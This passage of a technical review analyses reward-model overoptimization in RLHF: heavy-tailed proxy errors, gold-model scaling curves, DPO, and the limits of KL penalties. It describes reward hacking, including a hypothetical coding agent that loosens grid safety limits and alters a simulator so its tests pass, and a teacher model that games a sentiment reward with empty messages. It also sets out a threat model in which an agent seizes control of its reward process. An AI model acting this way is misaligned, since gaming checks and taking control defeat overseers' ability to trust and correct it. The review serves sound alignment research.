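Accuracy peaks at 2.4 nats and returns to its starting value at 10, while the proxy reward rises throughout. For best-of-n, Yano and colleagues estimate that the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at about 20,000 samples, or 8.9 nats. Every distribution here is light-tailed, so light tails alone don't make a large divergence safe.

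An error that averages zero for every value of V isn't enough either. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is standard normal and the error has a variance of 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. As the threshold on U rises, the average V stays bounded although V itself has no upper limit. (They give its limit as 0, but it is 1, because outputs with V near 1 need the smallest error to pass the threshold.)

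Dependence between the error and the true reward can also make heavy tails more harmful. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the true reward follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and large errors occur mostly on outputs with low true reward. With one choice of parameters, the error has the same 1/t² tail as the Pareto example, and outputs whose error exceeds 10 have an average true reward of 0.01. Raising the threshold on the proxy then drives the average true reward towards zero, its minimum, instead of back to its base value.

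### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues examined a reward model built on Pythia 1.4B and the 7-billion-parameter Starling reward model. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences that Llama 2 7B-chat had written. The Pythia model's scores and Starling's scores for Llama's text looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were less clear, with somewhat heavier tails than a normal distribution and one outlier.

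Random samples can miss rare errors, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's text, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that used it in 1% of answers would diverge from Llama by 13.3 nats and raise the average reward by only 0.02. By comparison, the Pareto construction raises the average reward by 20 with a divergence of about 0.01 nats.

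*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) provides similar evidence from a more recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. The paper fits normal curves to the top 20% of the model's scores. The fit was good in all nine additional examples, even though the rest of each distribution was skewed or had several peaks.

However, estimates of whether a tail is heavy or light are hard to trust. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) found that tests on toxicity scores can produce convincing but false results. An apparent change in tail shape with 2,000 prompts almost vanished with 30,000, and tails that looked heavy on a scale from 0 to 1 became light after a transformation that removed the limits. Zhou also notes that Kwa and colleagues didn't check whether their estimates were stable at different thresholds. A more basic limitation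 is that the theorem depends on errors as rare as one in 100 million outputs, and 16,000 samples provide little information about them. The search helps, but it covered only a tiny part of the space of possible sequences.

Optimisation can also reach parts of the reward model that ordinary text doesn't. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, trained a policy to attack a Skywork reward model by passing it raw token IDs, without the prompt or any requirement that the text make sense. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. The attacked model's score kept rising with divergence, while a separate reward model's score rose and then fell. The attack was unusually permissive, but it shows that a light reward tail on ordinary text doesn't guarantee one on the text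 that training produces.

Another experiment made an ordinary proxy reward heavy-tailed by raising its magnitude to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, the score from a stronger reward model first improved and then collapsed as divergence grew. The transformation preserves the ranking of answers, so it would not affect best-of-n, but it makes the tilted policy more sensitive to a few extreme scores. Penalties that respond more strongly to large probability ratios did better (discussed in a later section).

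### Many possible outcomes

A bounded reward with no extreme errors can still lead to disaster if an agent is good at finding unusual outcomes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies agents whose reward depends only on the outcome. The true reward lies between −1 and 1. The designer specifies a proxy, and the agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy that maximises the proxy.

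Marklund and colleagues compare an agent that knows nothing about its environment with one that knows its environment well but maximises an arbitrary reward. The first does little harm. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over. The second may rearrange the world into something useless or dangerous. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold v between the performance of these two agents. In one of their examples, a coding agent that runs a power grid earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated tests. It loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent acting at random would be unlikely to do either.

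Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information the proxy must contain about the true reward if a capable agent is to avoid catastrophe:

information ≥ (1/p) · KL(v‖b).

Here p is the highest probability of any single outcome being one that a capable agent could bring about, averaged over possible environments. The KL divergence is between two biased coins with success probabilities v and b, where b is the average true reward from optimising the best arbitrary reward, plus half its standard deviation. The factor 1/p appears because naming one good outcome isn't enough if the agent probably can't reach it. If each outcome is attainable one time in a thousand, the designer needs to identify about a thousand good ones before the agent can expect to reach one.

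Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem gives a total that large only for extreme values of b. With v = 0.5 and b = 0.01, the KL factor is 2.3 bits, so even if p is one in a billion, the minimum is 2.3 billion bits, or about 300 megabytes, which isn't prohibitive. For the KL factor to reach a terabyte, b would have to be about 2 to the power of −16 trillion.

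The proof also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about a nearly identical one. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a reward. They argue that grouping may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. Grouping helps a great deal when they aren't. For example, if each of 1,000 outcomes in a group independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being attainable, there is a 63% chance that at least one is.

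Another of their theorems supports limiting optimisation. In it, a KL penalty keeps the agent close to the best policies available without knowledge of the environment or the true reward. If some of those policies are better than others, then for any positive amount of information, some proxy containing no more than that amount beats the uninformed policies at some penalty strength. They call this "Goldilocks' law" because some optimisation helps but too much is catastrophic. The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy and penalty exist, but not that a designer can find them. It also assumes that the penalty keeps the agent close to uninformed policies that can do little harm, whereas a pretrained language model already encodes a great deal of information about the world.

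## How much divergence is too much in practice?

The divergence at which true reward starts to fall depends on the particular errors of the reward model, so theory alone can't determine it. Finding it requires measuring true reward at many divergences, which would take a very large number of human ratings. Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments in which a larger model provides the ratings instead of humans.

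### A model in place of the human

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the first systematic experiment of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its score as the true reward. They used this "gold" model to label the higher-scoring answer in each of 100,000 pairs as preferred, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy against one of the smaller models, the proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model.

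One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters rated "A sponge" highest of 10 answers, and the gold model gave it a score of 0.48. The highest-rated of 100 answers was a sentence about a tornado. Its proxy score was 0.90, compared with 0.23 for "A sponge", but its gold score was −0.34. The highest-rated of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. Results for a single prompt vary erratically like this, and the curve is smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

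The experiment measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from human preferences. Gao and colleagues name this as the experiment's main limitation. The two models also have the same architecture, so they may share mistakes that the experiment can't reveal.

### Two curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of KL(π‖π0), and let R be the gain in gold score over the base policy. Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted their data:

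best-of-n: R = d · (a − b·d),

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b·log d).

The constants a and b differ for each method and proxy. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient.) In terms of the divergence K, the best-of-n curve is a√K − bK. The gain at first grows with the square root of the divergence, as it would with a perfect, normally distributed reward, but a loss proportional to the divergence gradually overtakes it.

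The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·log d − b, so log d = a/b − 1 at the peak. Substituting these values back into the curves gives the rest of the table:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| KL at the peak | a²/(4b²) | exp(2a/b − 2) |
| Gain at the peak | a²/(4b) | b · exp(a/b − 1) |
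| KL where the gain is back to zero | 4 times the peak's | 7.4 times the peak's |
| Gain at half the peak's KL | 91% of the maximum | 95% of the maximum |
| Gain at twice the peak's KL | 83% of the maximum | 92% of the maximum |

The peaks are fairly flat, so a developer who misjudges the best divergence by a factor of two loses little, and stopping too early costs less than stopping too late. (One caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score for best-of-n, but that is the value of d at which the maximum occurs.)

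Gao and colleagues put their best-of-n curve through an unusually strict test. They chose its form after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the gold scores well in new runs with up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats). They didn't test the reinforcement learning curve this way, and it can't be right very close to the base policy, where its slope is infinite. They kept it because the alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

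A short calculation explains how such a curve begins, at least for tilted policies. Write U for the proxy reward and V for the true reward, as in the previous section. A slight tilt raises U in proportion to its variance and V in proportion to the covariance of the two. For the true reward, the square-root growth derived earlier for small divergences therefore becomes

gain in V ≈ √(2K) · Cov(V, U)/σ_U.

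Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, derive the next term, which is proportional to K. If that term is negative, the result has the same form as the best-of-n curve. They estimated both terms from texts that several people had rated, then predicted how human ratings would change as they tilted a separate set of texts towards higher proxy scores. Including the second term reduced the average error by 6% to 34% in their four settings. However, their main tests stopped at 0.1 nats and some others at 0.2, which is about the divergence of best-of-2. The calculation therefore doesn't explain why the same form still held at 10 nats.

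The second term can also be positive, so the true reward doesn't have to rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists other patterns that Khalaf and colleagues derived for methods like best-of-n. Depending on the conditions, the true reward can improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then improve. For example, a proxy that always exceeds the true reward by the same amount still ranks every answer correctly, so optimising it does no harm.

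### What moves the peak

Gao and colleagues' models are small by today's standards, and the values of a and b they found are of little practical use now. But later researchers have used the same experimental design to re-examine most of the findings.

The clearest finding was that the fitted curve depends on the size of the proxy. For best-of-n, a and b both changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a could be held constant across proxies, while b fell as the proxies grew. The formula for the peak's location has b inside an exponential, so small changes in b move the peak a long way. If a is 1, lowering b from 0.40 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 to 41 nats and raises the maximum gain from 1.8 to 2.2.

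Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, also found that larger proxies help. Their proxies were language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that judged which of two stories was better. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes. A 4-billion-parameter policy kept improving as its proxy grew to 14 billion parameters.

More preference data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did hardly better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped a great deal, but making four passes over the same ones didn't help. Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how a and b depend on the amount of data.

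They also found weak evidence that a proxy's accuracy on held-out comparisons might determine how well it withstands optimisation. Later results count against this idea. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that give only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set at every size, but policies trained with them had a lower peak gold score in seven of eight matched comparisons. The gold judge also gave verdicts without reasoning, which may have favoured judges of the same kind. When a different model compared the best stories from both kinds of training, it preferred the verdict-only side in only 42 of 80 cases. But accuracy was a poor guide even among reasoning judges. Training with a judge that had 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than training with a later version of the same judge that had 82.3%.

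Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected. Their 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than their 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from training, but the two peaked at almost the same divergence and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Raychev and colleagues, who used reasoning judges, found that larger policies peaked earlier. Their 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and their 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320, while smaller policies were still near their best when training ended at about step 460. However, they measured the peak in training steps instead of nats, so the larger policies may simply have moved away from the base policy faster.

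Developers can also collect new comparisons on the current policy's outputs and retrain the proxy. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve would imply for k such rounds, assuming that a and b stay the same and that each round covers a distance of d/k. Adding up the rounds gives

k · (d/k) · (a − b·log(d/k)) = d · (a − b·log d + b·log k).

Retraining therefore adds b·d·log k to the gold score, and each round adds less than the last. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested retraining with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, with most of the improvement in the first three, and a little remained after the fourth. The proxies also became harder to exploit, so the assumption of constant a and b was too pessimistic. Training each new proxy on the comparisons from all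 rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. It was safest to restart the policy from the base model each round, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization.

### A penalty that acts like early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. In a separate experiment with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, they varied the penalty coefficient. Higher coefficients made the divergence level off sooner, but the gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without the penalty. Adding a penalty therefore had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the run earlier. This is similar to the equivalence derived in an earlier section for an idealised learner.

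The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence. This fits the theory, since the tilted policy has the highest proxy reward for its divergence and a penalty pulls training towards it. But the gold score at a given divergence didn't improve. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters such as the learning rate, and they used mostly default values. They also noted that PPO already limits each update, which slows the growth of the divergence, and they couldn't explain why this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

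Lambert, by contrast, says that a higher penalty does reduce overoptimization at a given divergence, although reaching that divergence may take more steps. Gao and colleagues' results don't support this, but they come from one sweep of the coefficient in one setting, which isn't enough to rule it out.

If a KL penalty works like early stopping, the right coefficient should halt the policy near its peak. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found this hard to achieve. They repeated the experiment with open models, using a policy of 1.4 billion parameters and a gold model of 7 billion, and flipped 25% of the preference labels to simulate disagreement among human raters. With a single proxy of 44 million parameters, the gold score stopped falling only at a KL coefficient of 0.2, which also made the final policy considerably worse. They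 then trained five proxies from different random seeds and used either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among them. With either rule, a KL coefficient of 0.01 was enough to prevent overoptimization without noticeably reducing performance. How much divergence is safe therefore depends on how the proxy scores are combined as well as on the KL penalty.

Loosening the constraint can also improve results across the whole range that a developer tries. Raychev and colleagues tested five penalty coefficients from 0.1 down to 0.002, using a version of direct preference optimization (DPO) that samples new answers from the policy as it trains. The peak gold rating, on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, was 357 at 0.1 and 1,122 at 0.002, the highest of the five. The researchers had only smoothed records of the divergence, so they didn't try to identify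 a safe limit. The ratings are compatible with Gao and colleagues' curve if all five runs stayed on its rising side.

A high gold rating didn't mean the stories were varied. For one pairing of policy and judge, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line.

### Overoptimization in direct preference methods

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with ordinary DPO, even though it uses no separate reward model and draws no new samples during training. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, with seven values of β. In place of the gold model, GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries with the ones in the dataset.

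They tested DPO and two relatives. Let z be β times the difference between log(π/π0) for the preferred answer and for the rejected one. The three losses are

DPO: −log σ(z),

IPO: (z − 1)²,

SLiC: max(0, 1 − z).

With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as β shrank and the divergence grew. Under loose constraints, the policies often performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. IPO was the least prone to overoptimization and ended at lower divergences for the same β. Its loss rises again once z exceeds 1, whereas DPO's keeps falling as z grows. The smallest model moved furthest from the base policy and began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to it.

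Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in K. A quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve. The data therefore confirm the hump but aren't enough to choose between the two formulas.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that many different policies can fit the preference data equally well. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, equally likely under the base policy, and the data contain two comparisons, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other preferring the second to the first. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy gives these two answers equal probability. This is true whether each gets half or both get almost none and the policy nearly always produces the third answer, which no judge has seen. In a small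 simulated task with one preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

The usual training statistics did not show when to stop training. For DPO and SLiC, how accurately the policy's implicit reward ranked pairs of answers was almost unrelated to the quality of the policy's summaries. A developer using these methods therefore has to judge samples from the policy during training.

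### Matching the budget to the preference data

If a proxy is only as good as its data, then the amount of data should help determine how far to optimise it. Aouad and colleagues derive a law for this. With M comparisons and a budget of K nats, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows as

√( min(K, log M) ).

In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The learner sees which response is better in each of M pairs, without knowing the prompt in advance. The most that any policy can gain is then

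σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ).

The part that depends on K is the familiar bound σ√(2K). The part that depends on M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the learner knows nothing about the rest, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. Of the responses that do appear in the data, about 2pM suit the prompt. Let Z be the reward of the best of these above the average, or zero if none is better than average. For any t > 0, the average of exp(tZ) can't exceed one plus the sum of the averages for the individual responses, so

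E[exp(tZ)] ≤ (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2).

Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2,

and the best choice of t turns the right-hand side into σ√(2 · log(1 + 2pM)). Even a learner that identified the best response in its data every time could gain no more than this.

Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to the upper bound. They choose about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which takes at most M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. The policy draws up to e^K suitable responses from this set and returns the highest-ranked one, with a divergence of at most K. For large budgets and datasets, it gains about σ√(2 · min(K, log(p√(2M)))). This is within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound, because log √M is half of log M. If the labels are noisy, ranking each response by its share of wins makes the gain grow at the same rate, but requires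 more data.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow in step with log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons. A smaller budget leaves some of the achievable gain unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. With ten times as many comparisons, the budget should rise by only 2.3 nats. If p is 1, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises log M from 10.3 to 12.6 and the achievable gain by about 11%.

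The law isn't enough to calculate the budget, because p is an idealised measure of how well comparisons for one prompt carry over to others, and nobody knows its value for a real dataset. With 300,000 comparisons, log(pM) is 12.6 if p is 1 but 5.7 if p is 0.001.

The model also leaves out the decline in true reward that makes large divergence budgets dangerous. Its proof uses an ideal proxy, which gives each response its expected true reward given the comparisons. With this proxy, any policy's average proxy reward equals its average true reward, so more optimisation can't make the policy worse. The theory therefore predicts the divergence beyond which further optimisation brings no benefit. The harm beyond that point comes from a trained reward model's departures from this ideal.

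To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and paired them into 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained ten proxies of each size on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 samples, a KL divergence of about 8 nats, and recorded the highest gold score at any n.

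They then fitted this peak score with a constant plus a multiple of √(log M), and compared the fit with three alternatives. An R² of 1 would be a perfect fit:

| Proxy and labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact labels | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy labels | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

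With exact labels, the fit was 0.989 for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxies and 0.972 for the 4-billion-parameter proxies. The noisy labels differed from the exact ones in about a third of the comparisons.

They also replaced best-of-n with the tilted policy, which they approximated by reweighting the 8,192 samples. The fits hardly changed, at 0.991, 0.989 and 0.970 for the three sizes. The law held even though the gold scores weren't normally distributed. For all four prompts they examined, the distribution leaned towards low scores.

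These results are strong evidence that the returns from more preference data diminish very quickly, but weaker evidence for the square root. Log M only doubles over the range tested, from 6.4 to 12.6, so its square root is nearly linear in log M. The tests couldn't distinguish the two forms for the smallest proxy, though they favoured the square root for the larger proxies with exact labels. The fits concern the height of the peak, not the divergence at which it occurs, so they support the recommended budget only indirectly. Each increase in M also added new prompts, and the smallest dataset covered just two, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of more comparisons on the same prompts. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and trained policies to future work.

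### Why KL does not compare methods

A KL budget that suits best-of-n or a tilted policy may be very wrong for PPO. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used much more divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak and to decline afterwards. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, best-of-n with 12,500 samples reached 8.4 nats, while PPO runs reached about 150 nats.

The difference arises because KL divergence counts every change in behaviour, whether or not it affects the reward. Suppose a policy begins every answer with a harmless phrase that the base policy uses once in 22,000 answers. That adds 10 nats of divergence without increasing the reward. Best-of-n makes few such changes because it only selects among the base policy's answers, and its divergence grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the result of the one before, so incidental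 changes can accumulate. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A small divergence can also have a large effect, since a policy can exploit a rare, extreme error while diverging by only a hundredth of a nat.

Two policies with the same divergence can differ greatly in quality. Choi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO and compared it with a tilted policy at the same divergence, about 0.04 nats. The trained policy achieved only half the tilted policy's gain, as scored by a separate reward model. Researchers also measure divergence in different ways. They usually estimate a trained policy's divergence from samples but calculate that of best-of-n from a formula that gives only an upper bound, as *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes.

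Gao and colleagues suggest the proxy score as another measure of how much optimisation has occurred. When they plotted the gold score against it, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the proxy and gold scores and reached a higher peak. KL divergence remains a useful guide within one method and one training setup. The gold scores of their two policies, which differed in size, peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

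## Does staying close to the base policy rule out harmful behaviour?

The last two sections dealt with average reward, but a developer may care more about particular acts, such as deleting a user's files, that the base policy almost never performs. A KL budget limits how often the new policy can perform them, but the limit is looser than "close" suggests. It is also weaker when the base policy is more likely to perform them.

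### What a budget guarantees about one rare act

Let p be the probability that the base policy performs the act at some point in an episode, and q the probability that the new policy does. Sorting episodes into those with the act and those without it discards detail, and discarding detail can't increase the KL divergence. Any policy within a budget of K nats therefore satisfies

q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ) ≤ K.

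The left side is the divergence between two biased coins, the same quantity that earlier sections used for right-or-wrong rewards. No tighter limit exists, because a policy has exactly this divergence if it multiplies the base probability of every episode containing the act by q/p and that of every other episode by (1 − q)/(1 − p). Once K reaches log(1/p), the policy can perform the act every time.

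| Base probability | Limit at 0.1 nats | Limit at 1 nat | Limit at 10 nats | Budget that allows certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7% | 22% | 100% | 6.9 nats |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% | 13.8 nats |
| 1 in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 52% | 20.7 nats |

For small budgets the limit is roughly K/log(1/p), so it falls only slowly as the act becomes rarer under the base policy. With a budget of 1 nat, making a one-in-a-million act a thousand times rarer lowers the limit from 9.5% to 5.9%. Keeping a one-in-a-million act below one episode in 1,000 requires a budget under 0.006 nats, whereas Ziegler and colleagues allowed 10 nats.

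The same calculation appears in robust optimisation, where the new distribution is the worst one that the environment might produce. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, credits Hu and Hong with showing in 2013 that a limit on an event's probability under every distribution within a KL budget is equivalent to a stricter limit under the base distribution alone. For an act to stay below 1% in every policy within 1 nat of the base policy, its base probability must be below about 1 in 10^46. With a budget of 0.1 nats, a base probability below about 1 in 6 million is enough.

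A KL budget completely rules out only actions to which the base policy gives zero probability. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss, 2026) states this property for the family of divergences it uses to study classifiers on shifted data. An ordinary language model gives every text some probability unless the developer blocks it.

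These limits describe the worst case, and a policy approaches them only if the reward favours the act. But they apply to a single episode, and an act with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per episode has a 63% chance of happening at least once in 1,000 episodes. If the budget is an average over prompts, the policy can also concentrate its divergence on some of them. With an average of 1 nat, it could use 13.8 nats on one prompt in 14, perform the one-in-a-million act there every time, and copy the base policy everywhere else.

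The KL bound does not prevent harm that the base policy already does readily. It may also allow harm that consists of ordinary steps. For example, if the base policy would be quite likely to write each e-mail in a fraud, the whole sequence may need little divergence.

### A base policy that only imitates

Developers rarely have a trusted policy whose probabilities they can compute. Instead, they train a model to predict the actions of people they trust to avoid certain outcomes. Cohen and colleagues ask whether a policy close to such a model is also close to those people's behaviour.

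A policy that stays close to an imitator of a trusted policy can still be far from the trusted policy itself, because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. For ordinary distances, two points that are both near a third can't be far from each other. Suppose the trusted policy τ never performs some act, and the imitator π0 performs it once in a million episodes. Then KL(τ‖π0) is about a millionth of a nat, so the imitation is nearly perfect by this measure. If a new policy π performs the act in 9.5% of episodes and otherwise behaves like π0, KL(π‖π0) is only about 1 nat. But KL(π‖τ) is infinite, because π does something that τ never does.

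The usual way of training an imitator allows this failure. Predicting people's behaviour as well as possible means minimising KL(τ‖π0), which is large if the imitator gives too little probability to something people do, but barely increases if it gives a little probability to something they never do. The RL agent is then constrained by KL(π‖π0), and how strongly this discourages behaviour people never show depends on those small probabilities.

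Watching more people decline a harmful act only slowly reduces how often a KL budget allows it. A Bayesian observer who starts out thinking every frequency of the act equally likely, and then sees people decline it n times, assigns a probability of 1/(n + 2) to their performing it next time. After a million refusals, a policy with a KL budget of 1 nat relative to the observer's predictions can still perform the act up to 9.5% of the time, and after a billion, up to 5.9%. In a situation unlike any the observer has seen, those refusals may be even weaker evidence that people will decline.

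### Little constraint in new situations

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues makes this last point precise for an idealised imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction over every computer program that could generate the data. A program n bits long gets a prior weight of 2^−n, so shorter programs start out more probable. In the theorem, trusted people choose the first actions in one long history, and the imitator π0 predicts how they would continue.

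Let U be the score that the agent maximises, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let V\* be the highest expected score still available at time t. Let N be an event that happens at time t for the first time, where an event is any condition on the history. Write ℓ(x) for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x. The theorem states that there is a constant d, the same for every U and N, such that for any target v below V\* some policy π has an expected score above v and

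KL(π‖π0) < ln 2 · [ ℓ(U) + ℓ(N) + ℓ(v·h) + d ].

Here h is the probability that the predictor gave to the history so far. (The paper states the bound with the bracket divided by log 2, which is also valid but looser than the bound its proof gives.) The divergence covers everything the agent does from time t to the end of its lifetime, in the worst case over what it might observe.

When something new happens that is simple to describe, the agent can start to pursue a nearly maximal score. The resulting KL divergence from the base policy is set by the length of a few short descriptions, and doesn't depend on how the trusted people behave or how long the agent goes on maximising.

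To prove this, we can turn any program that predicts the people's actions into a second program that makes the same predictions until N happens. After that, the second program searches for a policy with an expected score above v and predicts that the people will follow it. This adds Δ bits, where Δ is the bracket in the formula, so the second program's prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times the first one's. Because their predictions only differ after N happens, no amount of data from before N changes the ratio of their weights.

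Doing this for every program shows that the imitator always reserves at least a fraction 2^−Δ of its belief for the hypothesis that people will maximise U once N has happened. If π is the policy found by the search, then every sequence of actions y satisfies

π0(y) ≥ 2^−Δ · π(y).

The log-ratio log(π/π0) is therefore never more than Δ · ln 2. If Δ were 20 bits, the limit would be 13.9 nats, about the same as for an agent that is certain to take an action to which the imitator assigns a probability of one in a million. Most of the divergence comes when the agent switches to maximising. Once the agent has done this for a while, the imitator assigns a high probability to further maximising, so continuing adds little divergence.

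The agent doesn't have to start in a new situation either. It can copy the imitator, with no divergence, until a suitable event occurs.

The theorem concerns high scores, and connecting them with harm requires a further assumption. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent whose score is the sum of its rewards, which a very short program can compute. They assume that the only way to secure near-maximal reward permanently is to take control of the process that sets it and prevent people from interfering. The theorem then implies that a budget above Δ · ln 2 doesn't exclude such a strategy, even if none of the people imitated would ever attempt it.

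### Why more training data barely helps

As the record of trusted behaviour gets longer, more of the simple events have already happened and no longer count as new. ℓ(N), and with it the safe budget, therefore rises. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The proof uses the time step as a source of new events. Reaching step T is always a new event, and describing it takes about as many bits as describing the number T. However long the history, some later step has a number with a very short description.

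The result can matter to an agent with a limited lifetime even if the simplest future time step is extremely far ahead. The next power of two is at most twice the current time step, and it can be described by its exponent. That exponent is 20 after a million steps and 40 after a trillion, which takes about one more bit to write. A million times as much data therefore raises this part of the bound by about 0.7 nats.

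The term ℓ(v·h) in the bound can change with more data, because h shrinks as the history grows, although Cohen and colleagues say that only ℓ(N) changes. The search needs v·h to determine when it has found a good enough policy. Since v is free, one can choose it so that v·h is easy to describe. For a history with a probability of 2 to the power of minus one trillion, specifying a suitable v·h takes about 40 bits for the exponent, plus some for precision and overhead. This term also grows only logarithmically, so the conclusion still holds.

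They compare the situation to self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions that even enormous datasets didn't contain. The comparison holds for novelty, but an unusual road doesn't by itself make a driver's predictions favour maximising some score.

### The teacher that said nothing

The teacher experiment by Cohen and colleagues tests whether staying close to a real language model also leaves room for harmful behaviour. The base policy was Mixtral-8x7B, a model trained only to predict text, which also played the student. The teacher's reward was a sentiment classifier's score, between 0 and 1, for each of the student's replies. The total KL budget was 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

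The teacher learned to send empty messages. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and empty exchanges used so few tokens that many fitted into one conversation. After a few of them, the base model gave further empty messages a higher probability, so continuing added little divergence. The teacher with a 20-nat limit also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more empty replies. A 10-nat limit was too tight for the teacher to change the spacing or stay silent reliably, but it used nearly all 10 nats to move towards this behaviour.

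GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons that each side won, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points:

| Comparison | Better teacher behaviour | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11% to 89% | 4% to 96% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15% to 85% | 29% to 71% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 18% to 82% | 14% to 86% |

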